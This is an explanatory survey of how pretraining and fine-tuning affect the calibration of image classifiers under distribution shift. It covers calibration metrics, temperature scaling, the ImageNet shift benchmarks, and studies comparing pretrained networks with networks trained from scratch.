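# How pretraining and fine-tuning affect classifier calibration under distribution shift

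## Confidence, calibration and shifted data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and they give a probability with each answer, such as 0.9 for "dog". A classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers with probability 0.9 are correct. Calibration matters when people use the probabilities to make decisions. For example, if a hospital sends only low-confidence diagnoses to a doctor for review, and the network is often confident and wrong, many errors will go unreviewed.

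Developers usually check calibration on in-distribution data, meaning test data drawn like the training data. In use, the classifier receives shifted data, which have the same classes but different inputs, such as images from a different scanner or another country, or drawings when it was trained on photographs. (Images that belong to none of the classes are a separate problem, called unrelated data here. Many papers use "out-of-distribution", or OOD, for both.) Calibration usually gets worse on shifted data, mostly towards overconfidence, because accuracy falls and confidence does not fall with it.

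A developer can train a network for a task from scratch, starting from random weights. The common alternative is to pretrain it on a much larger and more general collection of data and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task. Some pretrained models can also be used without fine-tuning. For example, CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on images paired with text, can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. A model used this way, with no task training, is called a zero-shot classifier. A fine-tuned model can therefore be compared with a network trained from scratch on the same task or with the zero-shot model it was fine-tuned from. It may be better calibrated than the first and worse calibrated than the second, in which case pretraining helped calibration and fine-tuning hurt it.

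### From class scores to calibration error

The last layer of a network with $K$ classes produces $K$ scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network's prediction $\hat{y}$ is the class with the largest probability, and its confidence $\hat{p}$ is that probability. For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first class with confidence 0.67.

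Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1],$$

where $y$ is the true class. This is top-label calibration, because it concerns only the probability of the predicted class. A stricter definition makes the same demand of the whole list of $K$ probabilities, but the top-label version is the more practical one, and expected calibration error measures departures from it.

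No finite test set can check the condition at every value of $p$, since hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual way round this is to sort the $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compare averages within each bin. Write $B_m$ for the predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ for the share of them that are right and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ for their mean confidence. The expected calibration error is then

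$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The table gives results for a hypothetical classifier that makes 100 predictions on in-distribution data and 100 on shifted data. In both cases, 60 predictions have confidence 0.9 and 40 have confidence 0.6, but fewer are correct on the shifted data.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right, in-distribution | Gap | Right, shifted | Gap |
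|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 (0.80) | 0.10 | 36 (0.60) | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 (0.65) | 0.05 | 18 (0.45) | 0.15 |

In-distribution, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. On the shifted data it is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.24.

The ECE on the shifted data can also be computed by subtracting accuracy from mean confidence over all 100 predictions, which gives 0.78 − 0.54 = 0.24. This works whenever every bin is overconfident, because the absolute values in the formula then change nothing and the weighted gaps add up to mean confidence minus accuracy. It fails for the in-distribution column, where 0.78 − 0.74 is only 0.04. The lower bin there is slightly underconfident, so its gap cancels part of the other bin's gap in the overall averages but not in the ECE. The ECE can therefore be larger than the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy, but never smaller.

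Models are usually overconfident on shifted data, and when every bin is overconfident, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. A low ECE therefore doesn't show that a model has stayed accurate. One model might keep its accuracy at 0.74 and its mean confidence at 0.78, while another drops to an accuracy of 0.54 and a mean confidence of 0.58. If all their bins are overconfident, both have an ECE of 0.04, although only the first has coped with the shift. The second model's confidence has fallen by about the right amount, which is valuable but different from staying accurate. Even a classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 equally common classes is perfectly calibrated if its confidence is 0.001 each time, though its predictions are useless.

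### Two scores that mix calibration with accuracy

Papers often report two other measures beside ECE, neither of which needs bins. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probabilities and the truth, averaged over the test set:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_{ik} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2,$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability of class $k$ for input $i$ and the bracket is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. (Some definitions also divide by $K$, so Brier scores from different papers need care.) Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, uses only the probability of the true class:

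$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{i,y_i}.$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and NLL. They are proper scoring rules, meaning that the true probabilities get the best expected score. ECE lacks this property, since a model that guesses at random can also get a perfect ECE. However, the Brier score and NLL respond to accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose a task has two equally common classes. A model that always answers 0.5 has an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.50 and an NLL of 0.69. A model that always has confidence 0.99 and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of 0.04, but its Brier score is about 0.10 and its NLL about 0.24. The second model is worse calibrated but scores much better on both because it is far more accurate.

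The Brier score can be split exactly into three parts, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) do in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*: Brier = uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty depends only on how common the classes are, resolution measures how far individual predictions depart from those base rates, and reliability measures calibration. A rise in the Brier score under shift may therefore come from lower resolution or worse calibration. NLL is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. A single prediction that gives the true class a probability of one in a million adds about as much to the total NLL as twenty predictions that give it a probability of one half.

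### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for a miscalibrated network leaves the network alone and divides all its logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With the logits 2, 1 and 0 from above, $T = 2$ lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51 and $T = 0.5$ raises it to 0.87. The order of the classes never changes, so the prediction and accuracy stay the same. To choose $T$, a developer takes labelled examples that the network did not train on and picks the value that gives the lowest NLL on them. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a 1958 calibration test by the statistician David Cox.

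Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular by showing that the networks of 2017 were badly calibrated and that the method largely corrected this. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the old five-layer LeNet had an ECE of 0.0485. A 110-layer residual network (ResNet) was more accurate but had an ECE of 0.1653, which a single temperature reduced to 0.0126. For a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.0548 to 0.0186. Miscalibration grew with the depth and width of the networks and shrank with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues offered a plausible explanation, though they did not claim to have proved it. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. Late in training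 on CIFAR-100, the NLL on test images got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports results for networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on datasets of birds and cars. Their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.0919 and 0.043, respectively, so pretraining did not guarantee good calibration. The paper did not compare them with networks trained from scratch on the same datasets.

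Temperature scaling assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. With two classes, for example, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a difference of about 2.2 between the logits. If predictions at that confidence are right 80% of the time on the held-out data, the best temperature for them is about 1.6, which lowers their confidence to 0.8. On shifted data, predictions with the same logits might be right only 60% of the time, as in the table above, and the best temperature would be 5.4. With the fitted temperature of 1.6, their confidence would still be 0.8. The fitted temperature reflects how often the network errs on the held-out data, and the formula doesn't adjust it when errors become more common.

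### The test sets

Research on shifted images relies heavily on alternative test sets for ImageNet classifiers. Five of them contain newly collected images:

- ImageNet-V2 is a set of 10,000 new photographs for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, closely followed the original collection procedure, and on which accuracy still fell by 11% to 14%.
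- ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), has 30,000 artistic renditions (paintings, cartoons, sculptures and so on) of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), has 7,500 real photographs, also from 200 classes, which its makers kept because a 50-layer ResNet got them wrong.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), has 50,000 sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
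- ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs of objects against random backgrounds and from random angles, and 113 of its 313 categories overlap with ImageNet, according to the reanalysis in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020).

The sixth, ImageNet-C, is synthetic. Hendrycks and Dietterich created it for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and compression, to ImageNet test images at five levels of severity each.

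The way these sets are built and scored directly affects calibration figures. The images in ImageNet-A were selected against one particular network, excluding any where that network gave the correct class more than 15% probability, so similar networks start at a disadvantage. For the sets with 200 classes, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) follows the usual practice of discarding the other 800 logits before computing anything. This raises the probability of every remaining class, so its ECE figures are not comparable with those computed over all 1,000 classes.

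### What shift did to the networks of 2019

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of calibration methods on shifted data. They trained residual networks from scratch on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), fitted temperatures on in-distribution data, and tested everything on 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. Among the alternatives was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The ECEs over all the corrupted versions were:

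| Dataset | Statistic | Plain network | With temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error on the image tasks, but it helped least where that error was largest. On CIFAR-10 it removed more than half of the median error but little more than a third of the upper-quartile error. On ImageNet it left more than twice the ensemble's error at both the median and the upper quartile. In a further test on advertising data, where the shift consisted of randomly replaced category labels in the inputs, it slightly increased calibration error, with a median ECE of 0.113 against 0.097 for the plain network. Accuracy and calibration both declined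 with every method as the corruption grew, and good calibration on in-distribution data did not usually carry over to shifted data.

Minderer and colleagues later measured how the best temperature changed as image corruption became more severe. Most of the networks they tested were slightly overconfident on clean ImageNet images and became more overconfident as corruption increased, so the best temperature kept rising. The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family, which its developers had trained with label smoothing (softened training labels that discourage high confidence), was underconfident on clean images, and its ECE improved as the images got worse. Its initial underconfidence offset the overconfidence that the shift produced, although its confidence had not become a better guide to its errors. After temperature scaling on clean images, the apparent advantage disappeared.

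The same trade-off appears under more realistic shifts. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration methods on eight tasks, including mammograms from different scanners and wildlife photographs from different places. For single models, the most reliable improvement came from adding unrelated photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the images in the ordinary held-out set, to the data used to fit the temperature. This lowered calibration error on shifted data but, on several tasks, raised it on in-distribution data. That would be expected if the texture images mainly raise the temperature, because a single temperature that suits harder data better will tend to suit easy data worse.

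Guo et al. and Ovadia et al. studied the networks of their time, mostly convolutional ones trained from scratch, so their results don't necessarily apply to neural networks in general. Minderer et al. found that the calibration of some newer families decays much more slowly under shift.

### How the number of bins can reverse a result

Reported ECE is an estimate, and the width of its bins can bias it in either direction. Wide bins hide miscalibration because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can only make the calibration error look smaller. Narrow bins inflate ECE because each holds few predictions, which makes its measured accuracy noisy. Since ECE takes absolute values, noise in either direction counts as error.

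Minderer and colleagues showed that the second error depends on how accurate the model is. For a version of ECE with squared gaps, which is easier to analyse, the upward bias in a bin with $n_i$ predictions is

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[C] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[C, A]\bigr),$$

where $A$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ is the confidence. The first term is the accuracy times one minus the accuracy, which is largest at 0.5 and vanishes at 1. The last term also favours accurate models, whose confidence tends to track right and wrong answers more closely.

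Two perfectly calibrated models can get different scores on ordinary ECE. If one has confidence and accuracy of 0.7 and the other has 0.95, then with 25 predictions in a bin, chance alone produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.07 for the first model and 0.035 for the second. The more accurate model looks twice as well calibrated, even though the true error of both is zero.

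The number of bins used to compute ECE can reverse a comparison between real models. Minderer and colleagues fine-tuned many versions of BiT, a family of pretrained residual networks, on ImageNet and applied temperature scaling. For a given number of bins, the relation between ECE and classification error was close to linear, but the sign of the slope depended on the number chosen. More accurate models appeared worse calibrated with few bins and better calibrated with many.

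Noise can inflate ECE more on shifted data, where accuracy is often nearer to 0.5 and some test sets are small. If the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A are divided into 100 bins of 75, a perfectly calibrated model can show an ECE of up to about 0.046 from noise. With 15 equal bins, the limit is about 0.018. Noise inflates large gaps much less, because it is as likely to shrink a true gap of 0.2 as to enlarge it. So a drop in ECE from 0.24 to 0.08 is safe to believe, but a ranking of models that differ by 0.01 may be an artifact of the binning.

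The effect of this choice varies. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which compares calibration methods for networks that label every pixel of an image, the ranking of methods stayed the same from 20 bins to 50. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of a language model that states its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins, because most of its answers used a few round numbers. Newer estimators avoid bins. *V-ECE* (2026), for example, proposes training a second classifier to predict the true class from the first one's probabilities, then measuring how far the two disagree. But *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that no estimator of the squared calibration error is reliable for every possible classifier without further assumptions. Minderer and colleagues recommend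 plotting ECE against classification error and looking for models that do well on both. In their data, the order of models by ECE alone changed with the estimator, but the set of models that no other model beat on both measures rarely did.

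## How pretraining changes the calibration of classifiers trained on top of it

The idea that pretraining improves calibration comes from a dispute over whether pretraining is worthwhile. In 2018, Kaiming He and two colleagues showed that object detectors trained from scratch could match pretrained ones if they trained for long enough, even on a tenth of the usual data, which suggested that pretraining mostly saved time. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) replied that accuracy was the wrong measure, because a pretrained network may classify no better than one trained from scratch and still have much more trustworthy confidence.

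The test compared two copies of a 40-layer Wide ResNet, a residual network with extra channels in each layer. One was pretrained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and then all its weights were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for 10 epochs (passes through the training data). The other was trained from scratch on the same CIFAR data for 100 epochs. The third task, Tiny ImageNet, consists of 200 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels. For this task, the pretraining data excluded those 200 classes, and fine-tuning lasted 20 epochs.

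Calibration was measured with a version of ECE in which every bin holds 100 predictions, and with a root-mean-square (RMS) version, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy so that large gaps count for more.

| Dataset | ECE, from scratch | ECE, pretrained | RMS error, from scratch | RMS error, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.064 | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.103 | 0.025 | 0.133 | 0.036 |
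| Tiny ImageNet | 0.070 | 0.029 | 0.085 | 0.042 |

Pretraining more than halved the ECE on every dataset and cut it by about three quarters on CIFAR-100. The real improvement may be larger, because bins this small inflate low errors most. The pretraining images did not have to resemble the task images. When Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, the RMS error on CIFAR-10 was 0.031, almost the same as with ImageNet.

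All of these figures come from ordinary test sets. The paper's "out-of-distribution" results use unrelated data such as textures, random noise and house numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the probability that an unrelated image gets lower confidence than a genuine test image. Pretraining raised this probability from 0.69 to 0.83 for networks trained on CIFAR-100, but only from 0.72 to 0.74 for Tiny ImageNet. A network can do well on this test and still be badly overconfident on blurred photographs of its own classes, so the 2019 results don't show how pretraining affects calibration on shifted data.

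### How much of the gain comes from accuracy

An overconfident classifier can become better calibrated in two ways: its confidence can come down towards its accuracy, or its accuracy can rise towards its confidence. If it is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, and mean confidence cannot exceed 1. So

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \mathrm{acc} \le 1 - \mathrm{acc}.$$

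The ECE of such a classifier therefore cannot exceed its error rate, so the maximum possible ECE falls as accuracy improves. For example, a classifier of this kind with a mean confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.94 has an ECE of 0.04. If pretraining raises its accuracy to 0.97 without changing its confidence, the ECE drops to 0.01.

Hendrycks and colleagues did not report accuracy alongside their calibration figures, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy. They claim that pretraining hardly changes accuracy. This holds in their experiment on networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images, which classified 87.3% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly without pretraining and 87.1% with it. But in another experiment, where the classes had unequal numbers of training images, pretraining made the 40-layer network used in the calibration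 experiment much more accurate. Even at the mildest imbalance, it cut the network's error from 15.8% to 7.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100. The imbalanced training sets were smaller than the full ones, which favours pretraining, but some gain in accuracy in the calibration experiment still seems likely. To explain the whole improvement in calibration on CIFAR-100, accuracy would have had to rise by about 8 percentage points at unchanged confidence.

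The pretrained network also trained on CIFAR for only 10 epochs, while the other trained for 100. If overconfidence builds up late in training, as Guo and colleagues suggested, a network that stops after 10 epochs at a low learning rate has less time to develop it. Pretraining makes such a short run possible, so the developer still gets the better calibration, but some of the improvement may come from the shorter training on CIFAR and not from what the network learned in pretraining.

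On Tiny ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced the pretrained network's RMS error only from 0.0415 to 0.0355, which suggests that the network's overall confidence was already about right. Hendrycks and colleagues give no matching figure for the network trained from scratch. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet of Guo and colleagues, a single temperature removed more than nine-tenths of the ECE, a bigger reduction than pretraining achieved on the same dataset. This comparison is rough because the networks and bins differ, but it suggests that a developer with some held-out labels could get much of the calibration benefit of pretraining on in-distribution data without pretraining.

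### More pretraining data

An ImageNet experiment by Minderer and colleagues fits this suspicion. They fine-tuned BiT residual networks on ImageNet after pretraining on one of three labelled datasets: ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, or JFT-300, which has about 300 million images. For each network, they fitted a temperature on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and measured ECE on the other 40,000. The table shows the results for a 50-layer network of standard width (R50x1) and a 101-layer network three times as wide (R101x3).

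| Pretraining data | Images | ECE, R50x1 | ECE, R101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

The pretraining data grow about 230-fold from the first row to the last. Accuracy rises consistently, especially for the larger networks, but the ECE of R50x1 stays the same. The ECE of R101x3 rises and then falls, but these changes are so small that the choice of bins could affect the result.

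The networks in the first row were pretrained on the task's own training images and saw nothing from outside ImageNet, so they are close to networks trained from scratch. On this reading, the experiment compares almost no outside pretraining with a great deal of it, and shows no difference in calibration once a temperature is fitted to each network.

Minderer and colleagues then varied the number of pretraining images and the number of training steps separately. Increasing the number of images had little consistent effect on ECE when the number of steps stayed the same. Training for more steps on the same images made the networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. In one pair of R101x3 networks, the longer run reduced classification error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

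Most users should probably accept worse calibration in exchange for higher accuracy. Minderer and colleagues calculated the total cost of a system that either accepts the network's answer, with a cost for each mistake, or refers the image to a person at a fixed cost. At practical referral rates, the more accurate network had the lower total cost in nearly every pair they compared, even though its ECE was higher.

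The kind of pretraining may matter more than the amount. SimCLR networks learn from images without labels, and ResNeXt-WSL networks learn to predict the hashtags on social media photographs. After temperature scaling, both families were worse calibrated at a given accuracy than BiT, a family of residual networks trained on ordinary labels. However, they also differ from BiT in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

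### Distillation against larger pretraining sets

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, downloaded 523 already trained ImageNet classifiers from two public software libraries and looked for pairs with the same architecture and training recipe except for one difference. These differences included pretraining on ImageNet-21k and knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities of another (the teacher) as well as, or instead of, the labels.

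Distillation improved ECE more than any other training method Galil and colleagues examined, including the larger pretraining set. The students were often better calibrated than their teachers, even when the teacher was poor, so copying the teacher's calibration can't fully explain the improvement. Galil and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that labels, which put 100% on a single class, push the student's confidence towards 1 more strongly than a teacher's softer probabilities do.

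The comparison has some weaknesses as evidence about pretraining. The distillation group includes a method that distills during pretraining on ImageNet-21k, so distillation and pretraining overlap. The number of pairs also differs between ingredients. All the tests used ordinary ImageNet images.

Across all 523 models, ECE had almost no correlation with accuracy or with the number of parameters. Within single families the correlation was often strong, but its direction varied. Bigger networks were better calibrated in the XCiT family of transformers but worse calibrated in the DLA family of convolutional networks. It is therefore risky to infer a pretrained model's calibration from its size or accuracy.

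Some of the best-calibrated models in the collection were vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and use attention to combine information from all of them. The best had an ECE of 0.0054. ViTs trained with other recipes did much worse, though some used similar amounts of data. Galil and colleagues therefore doubt that the amount of data explains why the good ones did well. They also point to ViTs with no pretraining that were excellent at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which is different from being well calibrated. In their example, a model is right 40% of the time and has confidence 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its ECE is 0.4.

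### Which pretrained models hold up on shifted data

A temperature fitted on in-distribution data may be far too low for shifted data, so how quickly a network's own calibration worsens under shift matters.

Minderer and colleagues measured calibration for 180 models from 16 families on 79 test sets: ImageNet, 75 corrupted versions of it, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. As corruption increased, ECE rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but combines them with fully connected layers. Neither family relies on convolutions, the small sliding filters used in a ResNet. The difference remained after temperature scaling on clean images, so initial underconfidence in ViT and MLP-Mixer does not explain it.

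Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated on clean ImageNet, but in most model families they had lower ECE than smaller models at high levels of corruption. On clean images, for example, the larger of two ViTs had a lower classification error than the smaller (11.8% against 19.4%) but a higher ECE (0.017 against 0.010).

Accuracy and calibration are even harder to separate under distribution shift than on clean data. On shifted images, models with more errors also had higher ECE, and for some families a simple power law, $\mathrm{ECE} = a \cdot \mathrm{error}^k$, fitted the relation well. Minderer and colleagues note that some correlation is unavoidable, since random noise in a network's outputs would raise both quantities. An overconfident network that makes more mistakes can also be more miscalibrated, by the inequality above. But the families followed different curves, so they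 differed in calibration as well as accuracy.

None of these results isolates the effect of pretraining. ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were all pretrained on large labelled datasets, yet BiT lost calibration faster than the other two. Minderer and colleagues conclude that architecture is a major determinant of calibration, and they suspect that the absence of convolutions helps. Some ViTs did badly in the survey by Galil and colleagues, which suggests that the training recipe matters too. The ECE figures from the BiT experiment with three pretraining sets are for clean ImageNet images only, so they can't show whether the extra 299 million images would have helped on sketches or blurred photographs.

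### Pretrained and from-scratch networks under real shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues made the direct comparison by training 420 models on eight datasets, each with a realistic shift in its test data.

| Dataset | Task | What differs in the shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 groups of animals | Subgroups absent from training |
| Entity30 | 30 broad groups of objects and animals | Subgroups absent from training |
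| CameLyon | Tissue slides, 2 classes | Hospitals with different staining |
| CXR | Chest X-rays, disease or no finding | Scanners, patients and disease rates |
| RETINA | 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | Countries and cameras |
| EMBED | 4 grades of breast density | Mammography scanners |
| iCam | 182 classes of wildlife photographs | Camera locations |
| DomainNet | 345 kinds of objects | Drawings, paintings and clip art in place of photographs |

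The training sets ranged from about 35,000 retinal photographs to about 272,000 images of tissue. Roschewitz and colleagues trained six architectures from scratch: two ResNets, EfficientNet, MobileNet, ConvNeXt and a ViT. They also fine-tuned five pretrained image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for a classifier to use. DINOv2 and MAE were pretrained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text. BioMedCLIP, which they used only on the medical tasks, was pretrained on 15 million biomedical images paired with text.

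Roschewitz and colleagues found that the fine-tuned encoders had lower ECE and Brier scores on shifted data than the networks trained from scratch, whichever recalibration method was used. The fine-tuned encoders were also better calibrated in-distribution. This was a demanding comparison because the methods applied to the networks trained from scratch included a strong calibrator that fits a separate temperature for each image. Recalibration improved the fine-tuned encoders too, so it was still useful after pretraining.

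The improvement was clearest in the Brier score, which Roschewitz and colleagues attribute partly to better accuracy. The lower ECE is more direct evidence about calibration, though better accuracy may have contributed to it too. If two networks are equally well calibrated on in-distribution data and their confidence drops by the same amount under a shift, the one that stays more accurate will have the lower ECE. That helps anyone who uses its probabilities, but its confidence does not necessarily distinguish correct predictions from mistakes any better.

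The pretrained encoders were also larger than most of the networks trained from scratch, so Roschewitz and colleagues checked whether size explained the result. Among the networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, which is the opposite of what we would expect if size were the explanation. They also compared a base-sized ViT trained from scratch with one of the same type fine-tuned from DINOv2, and the pretrained one was better calibrated. This rules out size as the explanation, at least for DINOv2. The ViT trained from scratch is a fairly weak baseline, since transformers usually need a lot of data to train well from scratch, but the main comparison also covers five other architectures.

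Differences in training data may explain why this size trend differs from that of Minderer and colleagues, who found that larger models stay better calibrated under shift. Most of their models had extensive pretraining, and all except CLIP had at least the 1.3 million images of ImageNet to learn from. A large network that starts from random weights and sees only 35,000 images can easily memorise them and become overconfident. Plausibly, greater size helps calibration under shift only when there are enough data, from pretraining or from the task, to make use of it, but neither group tested this directly.

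### Why the results are compatible

Read quickly, these studies disagree about whether pretraining improves calibration at all. They asked different questions, though.

| Study | Comparison | Labelled task images | Shifted data tested | Effect of pretraining on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | None against ImageNet | 50,000 for CIFAR | No | ECE more than halved |
| Minderer and colleagues, BiT networks | 1.3 million against 300 million images | 1.3 million | No | No consistent change after temperature scaling |
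| Galil and colleagues | With or without ImageNet-21k | 1.3 million | No | Helped less than distillation |
| Roschewitz and colleagues | None against large general encoders | About 35,000 to 272,000 | Yes | Better with every calibrator |

Pretraining improves calibration most clearly when the alternative is training from scratch and the task has at most a few hundred thousand images. A network trained from scratch on a small dataset has to learn edges, textures and shapes from the same images it uses to learn the classes, which takes many passes over them. During those passes, it can keep lowering its training loss by becoming overconfident. A pretrained network needs only brief fine-tuning. When the task has 1.3 million labelled images, a network can learn good visual features from them, so pretraining adds less.

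Temperature scaling also hides part of the difference because it removes average overconfidence, which is probably the main fault of a network trained from scratch on a small dataset. Minderer and colleagues applied it before comparing the BiT networks, while Hendrycks and colleagues reported their main results without it. A temperature fitted beforehand corrects much less on shifted data, so an advantage hidden on ordinary test images can reappear. Roschewitz and colleagues found that pretrained networks kept their lead on shifted data after every kind of recalibration they tested.

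This explanation fits the four studies but is not proven, since none of them varied both the amount of task data and the amount of pretraining and then tested on shifted images. The most informative test would compare networks that have the same architecture and differ only in their pretraining, using a task as large as ImageNet and shifted test data. If pretraining still improved calibration, a shortage of task data could not fully explain its benefit.

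### Whether the pretraining images should match the task

If broad pretraining helps because it teaches features that survive a shift, then pretraining on images similar to the task's might help more. Satellite imagery is a good place to test this because developers have built many encoders for it. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared eight encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images with seven pretrained on ordinary photographs. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its outputs, using four datasets with 2,600 to 24,800 training images each. As a baseline, they included an encoder with untrained filters. They then added simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. The table gives averages over the four datasets, with the corruptions at level three.

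| Encoders | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | ECE, cloud | ECE, noise | ECE, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images (8) | 0.847 | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary photographs (7) | 0.839 | 0.038 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Untrained filters (1) | 0.739 | 0.039 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

On clean images there was nothing to choose between the three groups in calibration, and even the untrained filters did as well as the rest. Under clouds and noise the untrained filters were by far the worst, which fits the idea that the calibration benefit of pretraining shows mainly on shifted data. (An untrained encoder with a linear classifier is not the same thing as a whole network trained from scratch, so this is only indirect support.)

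Surprisingly, the satellite encoders were worse calibrated than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Their average ECE was higher for every corruption at every severity, and the error was always overconfidence. Their accuracy on corrupted images was only slightly lower, so accuracy can't explain much of the gap. The extra spectral bands that some satellite encoders used can't explain much of it either, because on the two datasets where every encoder received the same colour images, the ECE under level-three cloud was still 0.44 for the satellite group and 0.25 for the photograph group. The gap also remained after temperature scaling fitted on clean images.

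Lehmann and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the satellite encoders' outputs, which changed less when the images deteriorated. On a similarity scale where 1 means that the arrangement of the outputs is unchanged, the satellite encoders averaged about 0.82 and the other group 0.61. If an encoder's output hardly changes, the confidence of the classifier on top of it will hardly change either, even when the image has lost the information the classifier needs. Errors with confidence above 0.9 on strongly displaced images made up about 14% of predictions for the satellite group and 6% for the other. But the evidence is correlational, and Panopticon, a satellite encoder built to work with any sensor, is a clear exception. Its outputs were also stable, yet it made the fewest such errors of all the encoders in this analysis.

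Lehmann and colleagues warn against blaming the pretraining images alone, because the two groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. Developers who pretrain on ordinary photographs often blur the images and alter their colours during training, which could prepare an encoder for these corruptions. Developers of satellite encoders mostly crop, flip or mask their images instead.

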